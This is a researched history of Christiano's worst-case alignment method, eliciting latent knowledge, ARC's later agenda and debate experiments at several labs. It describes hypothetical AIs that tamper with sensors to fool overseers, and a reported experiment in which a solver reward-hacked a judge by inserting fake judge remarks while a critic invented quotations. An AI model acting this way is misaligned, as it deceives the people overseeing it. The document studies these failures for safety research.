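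The hiring post is also some evidence that the departures led Christiano to leave sooner. In the fall of 2020 he was recruiting one or two people and hoped the team would keep growing. He told applicants that aligning GPT-3 was not a warm-up problem but "the real thing". He left a few months later. Hiring posts are naturally enthusiastic, and he may already have been thinking of leaving, but this one does not read as if he was about to hand over the team.

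If Amodei, Olah and the others had stayed, Christiano would probably still have gone back to theory, since he had long expected to. He might have gone back a year or two later, or done more of the work inside OpenAI. He published the worst-case method within months of leaving, so it might also have appeared later, but the problem he was trying to solve would still have been there.

### The team he left behind

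Christiano's team did not follow him toward worst-case methods. It continued under Jan Leike, and Christiano said in the question thread that he was still tentatively enthusiastic about its work. Hilton noted in 2022 that four of the seven people on the team at the time of the Anthropic split were still at OpenAI and that none had gone to Anthropic. One reader objected that these figures left out many people who cared about safety but worked in other roles. Hilton agreed that the figures were incomplete, but they are still relevant to what happened to this team.

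Most of OpenAI's alignment work was already applied before anyone left. The largest project trained models to summarize texts that the human trainers didn't have time to read in full. Weaker systems working on shorter passages helped oversee stronger systems working on longer ones, an idea closely related to amplification. About 70 people provided answers and judgments for training. In August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* still described the aim as learning from human feedback and helping people evaluate AI.

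The departures did more damage to interpretability. According to Hilton, most of that research at OpenAI stopped after the split. Several members of Olah's former team stayed, but most of them moved to other work. Christiano's team lost its leader too, but its main line of research did not depend on his theoretical project.

After Christiano left OpenAI, conceptual research and applied work no longer shared a team. At OpenAI, he had hoped that one group would take ideas from conceptual research to prototypes and then into real products. At ARC, he would have to persuade other organizations to adopt whatever he found. He planned to publish the ideas, talk with people at the AI companies and consult for companies that wanted to use them.

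## How did the worst-case method lead to eliciting latent knowledge?

Christiano arrived at the problem of eliciting latent knowledge by applying the test that had already ruled out amplification to imitative generalization. He looked for a single plausible story in which the method would fail, and found one in which what a model knows might not fit the terms in which people think. ARC's first technical report, published in December 2021, was about this mismatch.

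### One story is enough

In *My research methodology*, Christiano worried about AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, which he called egregiously misaligned. Most proposals for avoiding this depend on what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. He wanted a training method that would work regardless of those facts.

He alternated between thinking of a training method and thinking of a plausible story in which it failed, either because the AI became egregiously misaligned or because the method was not competitive. One story was enough to reject a method, even if the events in it were unlikely. He then tried to repair the method or find another.

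Christiano also checked whether his failure stories were plausible. In his story about ordinary human feedback, people rate predicted videos of what each plan will lead to, and the AI finds a plan that takes over the cameras. He asked how this could happen. The AI might change some configuration files, opening a security hole that people don't recognize, and send a harmless-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. If such details had contradicted something he knew about the world, he would have dropped the story and kept the training method.

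A commenter pointed out that programming language researchers use a similar technique. The goal is to find a training method that is safe in every plausible world. Nobody can check all the worlds at once, so the researcher keeps a list of worlds in which earlier methods failed. In each round, the researcher adds a world in which the current method fails, then looks for a new method that is safe in every world on the list. The search ends when nobody can think of another failure. This doesn't show that none exists, but Christiano told another reader that the distinction would not matter until he had a method with no known failure, which seemed a long way off.

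He thought the higher standard could make research easier in some ways. Thinking of one failure is often faster than measuring how a method behaves, and toy cases are fair tests of a method that has to work everywhere. If all his methods looked doomed, he could check the failure stories for contradictions, add an assumption about the world that ruled some of them out, or try to combine them into an explanation of why alignment was impossible. He would have counted such an explanation as a kind of success.

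### Is the task impossible?

Christiano guessed there was a 25 to 50% chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story. Many people thought this was far too high because they believed any algorithm would go wrong under some conditions. He admitted that his number came from "a soup of optimistic intuitions" and that one of his biggest worries was whether finding such a method was feasible.

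One of his reasons was that the project had seemed much harder ten years earlier. This is weak evidence, because the progress he listed included imitative generalization and using AI assistants to improve human judgment, and he had failure stories for both. Another was that people in theoretical computer science and mathematics surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out why they can't. He thought worst-case alignment resembled such problems, except that nobody could say exactly what made a failure story plausible. Cryptography had started similarly, with stories about how someone might learn a secret, and exact definitions of security came later.

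Dai said the comparison with cryptography had made him much more pessimistic and asked why it hadn't had the same effect on Christiano. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a real system before anyone builds it, and that the main problem is that people don't prioritize security enough. He conceded that he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where careful analyses had been subtly wrong.

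Christiano also had a strong feeling that egregious misalignment was avoidable. He had called it an extreme and somewhat strange failure, and a commenter objected because they both agreed it was the default result of optimizing for almost anything. Christiano changed the wording but kept the view. He compared the failure to unzipping a file and having the computer start sending every keystroke to a stranger. Insecure software may do this by default, he argued, but good programmers should be able to prevent it without knowing anything special about how compression works.

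Others objected that the stories were unrealistic, because no real network simulates physics in fine detail or reasons only from a list of axioms. Christiano agreed that networks would not be that simple, but he expected capable ones to do some of this, and he knew of no alignment method that works because a model is complicated. People are more likely to understand some part of a bigger, messier network, but less likely to understand all of it. This is a good reason to distrust a method that fails on toy cases, though it doesn't show how often the method would fail in practice.

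Shah liked the approach but doubted that he could use it himself. He thought one could object to any method by saying that nobody fully controls what patterns of thought a model learns, but Christiano wanted a story to explain what kind of model the training had produced, why it did well in training and why it later killed people. Christiano stopped adding detail when the story seemed plausible enough. Shah said he could not yet reproduce the intuitions behind that decision. So two careful researchers could apply the same method and disagree about which proposals it had ruled out.

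### How imitative generalization failed

Imitative generalization searches for notes that a person finds plausible and that help the person predict the data. In Christiano's failure story, the AI predicts a video by simulating the world as atoms, and it has learned where in the simulation to read off the data the camera will record. Notes that contain the atoms and this readout procedure predict the video perfectly without mentioning a person, a computer or whether someone has hacked the camera.

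Suppose someone adds to the notes a correct sentence about which arrangements of atoms are people, and the person reading the notes gives that sentence a plausibility of 1 in 1,000. The notes already predict the video as well as possible, so the sentence can't improve the fit, and it divides their total score by 1,000. The search therefore discards the sentence that would have made the notes useful.

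Christiano soon found a contradiction in this story, because no computer can simulate every atom of a world that contains the computer itself. But he could repair the story by supposing that the AI reasons about much of the world in rough, general terms that are still lower-level than people's, or alien to them. An explanation that linked those terms to human concepts would again be less plausible and predict nothing new. He concluded that the story could probably happen, and that he had to improve or replace imitative generalization.

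In 2019 he had been fairly hopeful that workers could find a way to get from simulated atoms to the people those atoms make up. The 2021 story explains why training might never lead to a search for one.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, made this missing link the main problem. They imagined an AI that protects a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video looks best. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some of them swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

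More cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough system could fool those too. Christiano and his co-authors wanted to get the truth from the predictor itself. To forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, the predictor must in some sense have predicted the theft. They therefore added a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

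The trainers can train the reporter only on cases they understand, such as videos in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will answer just as honestly in harder cases. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator finds the relevant information in the predictor and puts it into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator instead uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

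The two reporters would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" like this:

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

Training covers only the first two rows. If the people who label the videos make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and scores better than the honest reporter. Even when Christiano and colleagues made the problem easier by assuming perfect labels, the two reporters scored equally. This is the choice between M* and BAD from the post on inaccessible information, now with a specific task and way to fail.

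They also counted a case as a failure only if the model understood the question, knew the right answer and gave an unambiguously wrong answer. This let them put off arguments about what it means for a network to know something, because the human simulator fails even when there is no doubt that the model knows the answer.

### What happened to amplification and debate

The ELK report presents the worst-case method as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce the wrong reporter. The builder's first idea after the basic version is to have a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened.

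Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that they were used and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copies this observer now gets a wrong answer in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that copies an ideally thorough observer, who checks all 100. This reporter passes training but still misses an attack based on physics that no person understands.

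The builder next proposed using AI helpers, trained by debate, iterated amplification or a related method, to extend what people understand. Christiano and his co-authors assumed that these methods worked as well as anyone could hope, and that the helpers would honestly report whatever they could discover. They listed obfuscated arguments among the known obstacles but set them all aside, because Christiano thought the worst difficulties were those that remained even in this optimistic case. The same assumption removed a reader's doubt, raised under *My research methodology*, that perhaps no model is both useful enough to help and weak enough to trust.

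The breaker replied that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, makes many small adjustments that each reduce the network's error. It keeps whatever improves the predictions, whether or not anyone could explain why. The helpers have to advance human understanding through steps that people can follow, which may take more work. The ELK report gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor might take much less compute than training a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

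A competitive method can use only a little more computation than the unsafe one, so the helpers may run out of computation before people know everything the predictor knows. The vault AI might then exploit some property of transistors that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that seem harmless. A reporter that simulates the best-informed human would report that the diamond was safe.

This is the argument about a search that nobody can split up, restated in terms of the resources required. It is still not a proof. Christiano and colleagues noted that a builder could refute it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but they didn't see how to show this.

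Imitative generalization came next, because it uses gradient descent to search for a better human view of the world. The breaker answered that the most predictive view might not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber". Christiano and his co-authors called this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the model and people divide the world into different things.

They thought they could still make progress. They compared their situation to aliens giving people the code of the simulation those people live in, along with a program that turns it into video. Discovering the simulation's rules through science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching parts of the running code to familiar objects might take only a few. The difficulty was explaining how people would recognize the right match.

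### Making honesty the easier answer

Since better data could not separate the two reporters, the builder tried to make training prefer the honest one for some other reason. Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties and found a possible way around each:

| What training penalizes | Why the honest reporter might win | How it could still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs only definitions of human concepts, while the simulator needs a person's whole view of the world | With a large enough predictor, the definitions become more complicated than that view |
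| Computation | It can reuse the predictor's work | The human reasoning needed in training may be cheap, while reading a predictor with 10^13 parts is expensive |
| Using late steps of the prediction | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the video | What people will believe may be settled before the theft is |
| Working with many different predictors | A translation fits only one predictor, while the simulator works with any that produces a video | The simulator can check for the expected predictor and answer nonsense for all others |

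The third and least obvious weakness appears if a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can't yet determine whether the theft will happen, but it can already predict with certainty that people will see nothing wrong. A reporter that answers as early as possible could say "yes, the diamond will stay" as soon as it can infer that either the diamond will stay or people will think so.

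Some of these failures were more serious than others. Christiano and his co-authors thought a clever choice of training questions might still give honesty a large enough advantage in computation. By the end they were unsure whether the problem had a fundamental obstacle or only a series of technical ones. Christiano gave a 50% chance that ELK had a worst-case solution.

The worst-case method ruled out relying on debate or amplification as a complete solution, but the researchers still saw both as useful tools. If they had been given a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would have pushed both as far as possible to improve human understanding. They would also have trained many different reporters and treated a plan as dangerous if any one of those reporters reported tampering.

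### Whose standard was it?

The worst-case method has researchers routinely criticize their own proposals. Christiano proposed imitative generalization, then himself found a story in which it failed. The ELK report gives a similar history of his interest in ontology mismatches. He had worried that gradient descent might produce an AI with aims of its own, and hoped to use imitative generalization to learn what such an AI knew without training the AI itself. He then saw that people might not be able to use this knowledge even if they had it. This history is evidence that the program's own discoveries drove at least the last stage of the change.

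But others had used a similar standard before him. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues related their method to the "methodology of foreseeable difficulties", which Yudkowsky had described in 2015. They said they were more open to strange counterexamples and more interested in the daily process of research, and they did not claim that aligning powerful AI required their method. They also wrote that MIRI's researchers deserved significant credit for their interest in ontology identification, the problem of matching a model's concepts to people's, long before the Alignment Research Center (ARC) took it up. They thought one of Yudkowsky's earlier discussions contained essentially the same counterexample as the human simulator. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, presented its main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise account of the difficulty,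 and did not claim that ARC had discovered the problem.

A commenter on *My research methodology* ranked approaches by how cautious they were. The least cautious developers are satisfied once they can tell a story about how their method works. The next group looks hard for failures but accepts a method if failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome. Christiano was more cautious still and wanted no plausible failure at all. The commenter ranked MIRI as the most cautious because it seemed to want a written safety argument whose concrete premises were each very likely to be true. Christiano answered that this standard was a later stopping point and did not seem like a different methodology.

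Christiano was therefore working much as his critics had recommended, on a problem they had already named, but this doesn't show that he learned the method from them. By his account he was already thinking about the worst case in early 2018, after several years of contact with MIRI's ideas, and the footnote mentions a resemblance but not where he got the method. The evidence best supports the view that outsiders had the standard and the problem first and may have influenced his choice of both, while he and his colleagues showed that amplification, debate and imitative generalization failed to meet that standard.

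Under the worst-case method, a general doubt about whether safe parts add up to a safe whole does not defeat a proposal until someone describes a particular model and how it goes wrong. Dai's translation example already came close to such a description, which may be one reason Christiano remembered it.

### Good enough in practice

Christiano described Irving as having the more typical aim of finding something "good enough to work in practice". Someone with that aim would read the counterexample about gradient descent and science differently. For Christiano, the counterexample counted as long as training might give a model knowledge that helpers lacked the resources to explain. A practical researcher would ask how much of this knowledge there is, how much of it matters for safety, and how capable models must be before the gap becomes dangerous. Experiments can help answer these questions,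 and a researcher can reasonably keep working on debate in the meantime.

Christiano and colleagues did not call that position unreasonable. They noted that some people expected to manage with weaker AI systems, trained by debate or similar methods, which would then help solve the rest of the problem. But they feared that a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterward, with little warning and no time to invent another. If progress is slow enough to show the failures coming, Irving's standard wastes less effort, since it does not discard useful methods over problems that may never arise. But if progress is very fast, his standard may leave developers relying on a method just as it stops working.

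### What ARC did next

The ELK report expressed optimism about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem was hard. Christiano gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year, enough to qualitatively change the team's picture of the problem. ARC also ran a contest for solutions, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* mentions.

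On 25 November 2022, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Christiano, 2022) described a different approach that does not need the model to report anything. When people check the vault during training, the camera shows a diamond because there is one. If a new plan leads the model to predict the same picture for a different reason, the developers can treat the plan as suspicious, even if they can't tell what the reason is. On AXRP (2023), Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, compared ordinary anomaly detection to factory inspection. An inspector may not know what a bad widget looks like, but knows that the average widget is good and can pull out the unusual ones. ARC wanted to detect unusual reasoning inside a network in the same way.

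The idea began in an appendix to the ELK report, which suggested comparing the "reasons" why each reporter gives consistent answers. ARC was probably more excited about this than about any other approach, though it could not say exactly what a reason was. In 2022 it began to develop a formal answer, called heuristic arguments. By the end of the year it had turned the idea into a research program, but had neither solved ELK nor shown why it was hard. The forecast was partly right at best, and it was too loosely worded to score more exactly.

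ARC later added another use for such explanations. *Low Probability Estimation*, by a former ARC researcher, explains that developers who can test a model on only 10,000 inputs will probably never see a catastrophe that happens less than once in 10,000 inputs. An explanation of how the model works might let them estimate the risk anyway. The same researcher's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* discusses the obstacles to the original use. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes how ARC then moved to simpler networks and to a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. According to this conjecture, if people can estimate a quantity by running a system on random inputs, they should be able to estimate it at least as well by analyzing how the system works.

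The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since shown this for one simple kind of network in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. The networks are untrained, with random weights, and the task is to estimate a network's average output. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², where n is the width of the network and ε is the acceptable error. ARC's method takes time proportional to n/ε² and never runs the network. On networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling for the same accuracy, although it often took longer on real hardware. It could also sometimes estimate the chance of an event 100 times too rare for sampling to detect, with an error below 30%.

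These results are averages over random weights, so they fall far short of a worst-case guarantee. ARC compares them to the first step of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder second step. Irving commented on a draft of the post, so he was still in touch with this work long after he and Christiano stopped working together.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes how ARC hopes to use such estimates. Researchers would follow a model's structure as it develops during training, use this to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train it further until the estimate was acceptably low. Winer, who works at ARC but was not speaking for all of it, listed anomaly detection as optional, so the part of the agenda that came most directly from ELK is no longer essential. On its website, ARC still explains why it rejects methods that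 have a plausible failure story, but it describes its current research as a search for formal explanations of how neural networks behave.

Christiano spent part of this period working on AI safety for the US government. In 2026 he returned to lead ARC and also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company he left in 2021. In *returning to arc* he described ARC's plan as two bets. The first was that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thought very likely to pay off. The second was that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gave it less than even odds. The ELK report had raised a similar question about helpers, asking whether understanding what gradient descent finds has to be much harder than finding it. In 2021 the breaker needed only the possibility that it is much harder, but ARC's current plan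 depends on it not being much harder.

Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems made its work obsolete. His 2021 estimate of 25 to 50% was for a different outcome, that he and others could find a method that looked sound on paper. He was more confident in the existing methods of alignment and control taken together, giving them a 20 to 30% chance of breaking down before AI became broadly superhuman. He considered ARC's approach the most promising backup if they did. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him in November 2026, reported that Christiano gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligent AI under control.

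Christiano also thought that in 2016 he had focused too much on inventing new methods and had underrated scientific understanding of how AI systems work. He now believes the large majority of alignment research should aim at such understanding, with a little effort left for the most promising new methods. He counts ARC's work among those methods.

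## Did the rest of the program change direction too?

Most of the program did not change direction. Irving kept working on debate at three more organizations, a group at Anthropic made debate its main approach to supervising strong models, and OpenAI's alignment team trained models to help people check other models' work. They all had access to the same objections and negative result as Christiano. If these had been enough to make any careful researcher give up on debate, the others should have given it up too.

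### Who carried on, and what they knew

Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He left DeepMind in December 2023 for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where he started in April 2024, according to *Reflections on AISI*. In 2026 he left AISI for family reasons and co-founded a nonprofit, Resolution, with colleagues from AISI and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Debate is one of several approaches in Resolution's plans.

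These researchers knew about obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the faulty step. Irving commented on drafts of the report that described them, and Barnes and Christiano also thanked Amanda Askell, John Schulman and Jeff Wu for helpful conversations. In the workshop talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) presented debate between AI systems, with a human moderator, as Anthropic's primary agenda for getting true answers to questions people can't answer themselves. He described the agenda as a fork of the work that Irving, Christiano and Amodei began in 2018, and listed Barnes's report among its main sources. Jared Kaplan, who had commented on a draft of *My research methodology*, also gave help or feedback on Anthropic's debate work, so at least one person at Anthropic knew the case for the worst-case method early.

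Irving knew about obfuscated arguments when he decided to continue in 2021, but he told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, in 2026 that he had not fully understood them until a couple of years earlier. So his decision was probably not a considered judgment that debate could work despite them.

### OpenAI kept the critic

OpenAI's team used only one part of debate, the opponent who points out flaws. William Saunders, who had built the web interface for the debates between people, led a 2022 study in which models wrote critiques of summaries. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report that such critiques helped people find flaws, and that OpenAI researchers later got similar results with code. The critics also reported problems that didn't exist. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were harder to criticize,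 so it was unclear which side would gain as models grew.

This is only the first exchange of a debate, so it doesn't depend on splitting up a long argument.

OpenAI researchers also studied supervision by weaker models. In one line of work, they trained strong models on labels from weak ones and found that this could bring out abilities the strong models already had. In another, they trained a model to write solutions that a small model could check. Like debate, the second approach pits models against one another, but Elasky and colleagues note that its goal was readable reasoning rather than true conclusions.

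Irving told 80,000 Hours how, as an outsider, he saw the leading companies' work by 2026. He believed, but wasn't certain, that since o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, they had been training models partly on other models' judgments of their work. He described the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a mixture of character training, close monitoring and scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. On this account, part of the old program has become ordinary practice, though in a form closer to criticism than to debate. Irving thought the mixture could work but knew of no strong argument that it would still work on superintelligent systems.

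### Anthropic's first debates between models

Anthropic's early attempts at debate went badly because the models did not respond to their opponents' arguments and lost coherence over several rounds. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a simpler version in which each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's.

The debaters were versions of Claude 2, and the questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with passages several thousand words long. Each question had two possible answers. The judge, also a model, could not see the passage, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in it. Debaters were rewarded for making the judge more confident in the answer they argued for, and the judge was trained on the correct answers.

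After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the questions stayed at about 67%. But accuracy did not clearly rise as the two debaters became stronger together, although debate's supporters would hope it would. It was also much lower when one debater was much stronger than the other.

Anthropic's agenda dealt with obfuscated arguments by letting a debate end undecided when neither side made a complete and convincing case. The judge then doesn't have to rule on an argument that nobody can assess. But this leaves the question unanswered, and Barnes and Christiano had feared that many important questions would be of this kind.

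*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used the same kind of hidden passage and trained debaters over several turns. The training improved judge accuracy, but hidden passages make such results hard to interpret, because a debater who can read the story helps the judge just by quoting the right sentence. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so some of the gain probably comes from finding evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning.

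### A way to stop rewarding obfuscation

Irving and the theorist Jonah Brown-Cohen tried to repair the rules of debate. Brown-Cohen and others had already designed a version that avoided obfuscated arguments by making the debaters write out the whole argument. For a large piece of software, that would mean explaining why every line works. This is reliable but loses the efficiency that made debate attractive.

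*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) kept the splitting of claims into subclaims but changed what the opponent has to do. In the older rules, Alice splits her claim and Bob must pick the false subclaim. In the new rules, Bob (the estimator) only has to say how likely each subclaim is, and Alice (the prover) picks where to look next.

Alice first answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for that answer. They then repeat these steps:

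1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. A random draw from Bob's new probabilities determines which subclaims count as true for scoring, and so whether the current claim would be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's score is the opposite of hers.
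4. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round, a person decides whether the remaining claim is true, and that decision replaces the random draw. Alice also receives a small reward at the start that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true. Exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. Under the old rules, Bob has a 10% chance of picking the false one, and his chance of reaching the flaw shrinks with every further round. Under the new rules, he can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Both statements fit his view that the main claim is false, so Alice can't catch him in an inconsistency.

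She can still pick a subclaim and say that 90% is too low. If a person then checks it, she gains 0.1 when it is true, which happens 90% of the time, and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying that 90% is too high also gains her nothing on average. Bob has beaten an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw, because his probability estimates were as good as hers.

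The general proof depends on the same idea. Bob only needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to construct them by playing Alice against herself many times and correcting Bob's numbers whenever she finds a pattern in his errors. This method works on average over many questions, and Bob has to adapt to an Alice whose strategy is already fixed.

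### What an honest argument needs

An honest Alice must be able to beat a Bob who denies a true claim. If the probabilities Bob then gives for the subclaims support the claim, they contradict his earlier denial and Alice earns a reward. If he lies about the subclaims too, she pursues the lie through further subclaims until a person decides. The stakes rise each round so that a gain near the end outweighs earlier losses.

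But Bob can also spread a lie across many subclaims. Suppose a true claim depends on 1,000 subclaims all being true. Bob says that exactly one of them is false and that each has a 0.1% chance of being the false one. Each of his probabilities is almost right, but together they imply that the main claim is certainly false. Alice would gain very little by challenging any one of them. Long proofs have this structure, and so do many plans in which every step must succeed.

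Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of having the wrong answer. An argument is ρ-stable if the probability that its conclusion changes is never more than ρ × ε. The chain of 1,000 subclaims has ρ = 1,000. Their example of a much more stable argument, with ρ = 4, is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, Bob would have to give each supporting study a 25% chance of being wrong, and an error that large is easy to expose.

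The value of ρ also affects how hard training is. With d rounds of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For six rounds, that is about 1 in 16,000 if ρ = 4 and 1 in 10,000,000 if ρ = 10. Bob has to keep a dishonest Alice's gains below this amount, and the bound on his computation grows with the square of the precision he needs. The bound also grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For q = 10, that factor is over a billion. The bound is an upper limit from a proof, and real training might need far less computation, but it is a reason to prefer short lists of subclaims and very stable arguments.

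Alice must also know the answers to the subclaims she uses, and Bob must have roughly the same knowledge and skill as Alice. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory treats them as the same model or similar ones. A stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

If no stable argument exists, an honest Alice may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because Bob can still defeat false arguments, so they count it as a loss of usefulness and not of safety. Three of them, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the proof. The corrected paper is from July 2026.

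### Barnes was not persuaded that much had changed

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained the method to other alignment researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are. She had always seen the difficulty as telling good long arguments from bad ones, since anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. As far as she could see, the new rules did not rescue the honest arguments in the examples from her 2020 report.

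Barnes also thought stability was a strong requirement, since it excludes arguments in which small errors add up. Some things that models know may have no compact, stable argument behind them, and she gave Christiano's example of learning to translate without paired texts. She did see ways forward, since obfuscation might be rare in practice, or the debaters in her experiments might have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

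Irving replied that he agreed. He wanted more experiments with people and new question sets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments, because he thought most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. He and Brown-Cohen had already written that their method did not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's at AISI, pushed back a little, suggesting that most people who knew about the problem had not realized that dishonest arguments could be beaten this way, and so should change their minds.

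Barnes seems right about the practical question. The proof removes the reward for one kind of cheating, which is progress, but the physics debates failed because honest people could not make arguments short or robust enough for the judge. Nobody has shown that they could under the new rules. Even a complete success would not answer Christiano's main objection. Barnes noted that it would not solve ELK, since models may know things without having an argument for them that a person could understand.

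The first attempt to train models this way also failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator from a language model with about one billion parameters. They used questions from QuALITY and had larger models check the final subclaims. The players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the strategies that should win in theory and the ones training finds. They may be right, but a model this small also has trouble following the rules (the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability), and results from one small model can't separate the two explanations. Resolution recognizes the same danger in its plans, calling debate useless if training can't reach the safe outcomes.

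### Debate as a way to train models

The strongest evidence for debate so far comes from Google DeepMind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic would stop a model from fooling a weaker judge during training. Brown-Cohen took part, as did Shah, whose questions had led Christiano to describe his change of mind.

They used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, but hid the answers from the training process. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution, while in the debate version it also saw a critique written by another copy of the stronger model. The judge voted eight times. If six votes accepted the solution, the solver got 0.75 points and the critic got 0.25. Training improved the solver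 and the critic at the same time and left the judge unchanged.

Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat by inserting remarks in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its answers. The judge's written checks shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

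Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate (74.7%) than without it (72.6%). Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues rightly put more weight on the stability. Developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

However, the critic did not become an honest expert. In early trials with no word limit, it won nearly every time by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer. They think debate training teaches models to fool the judge unless a restriction like this prevents it. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The solver still improved, perhaps because a correct solution remained its best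 defense.

Another of their tests bears on the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They gave the critic the correct verdicts during training and rewarded it for convincing the judge of them. Even in mathematics, knowing the truth was not enough to win, because the critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge.

### When a critic helps the judge

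Elasky and colleagues studied the judge's role without training any models. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming or visual logic problem, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. They tested five pairs of models and compared the results with those from a version where the proposer argued alone.

Debate helped in three of the five pairs. It improved a balanced score for recognizing both right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no clear difference in the other two pairs, where the critics were no better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and the judges often summarized what the critic had said without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern makes sense because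 a critic who knows no more than the judge has little to add.

Taking away the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra rebuttal helped during training, but only when they had weakened the judge. So most of the benefit measured so far comes from one good critique. These experiments barely test the long exchanges that the 2018 theory relied on. Irving told 80,000 Hours that models stop reasoning coherently after a couple of turns of back-and-forth, while people can argue for hours.

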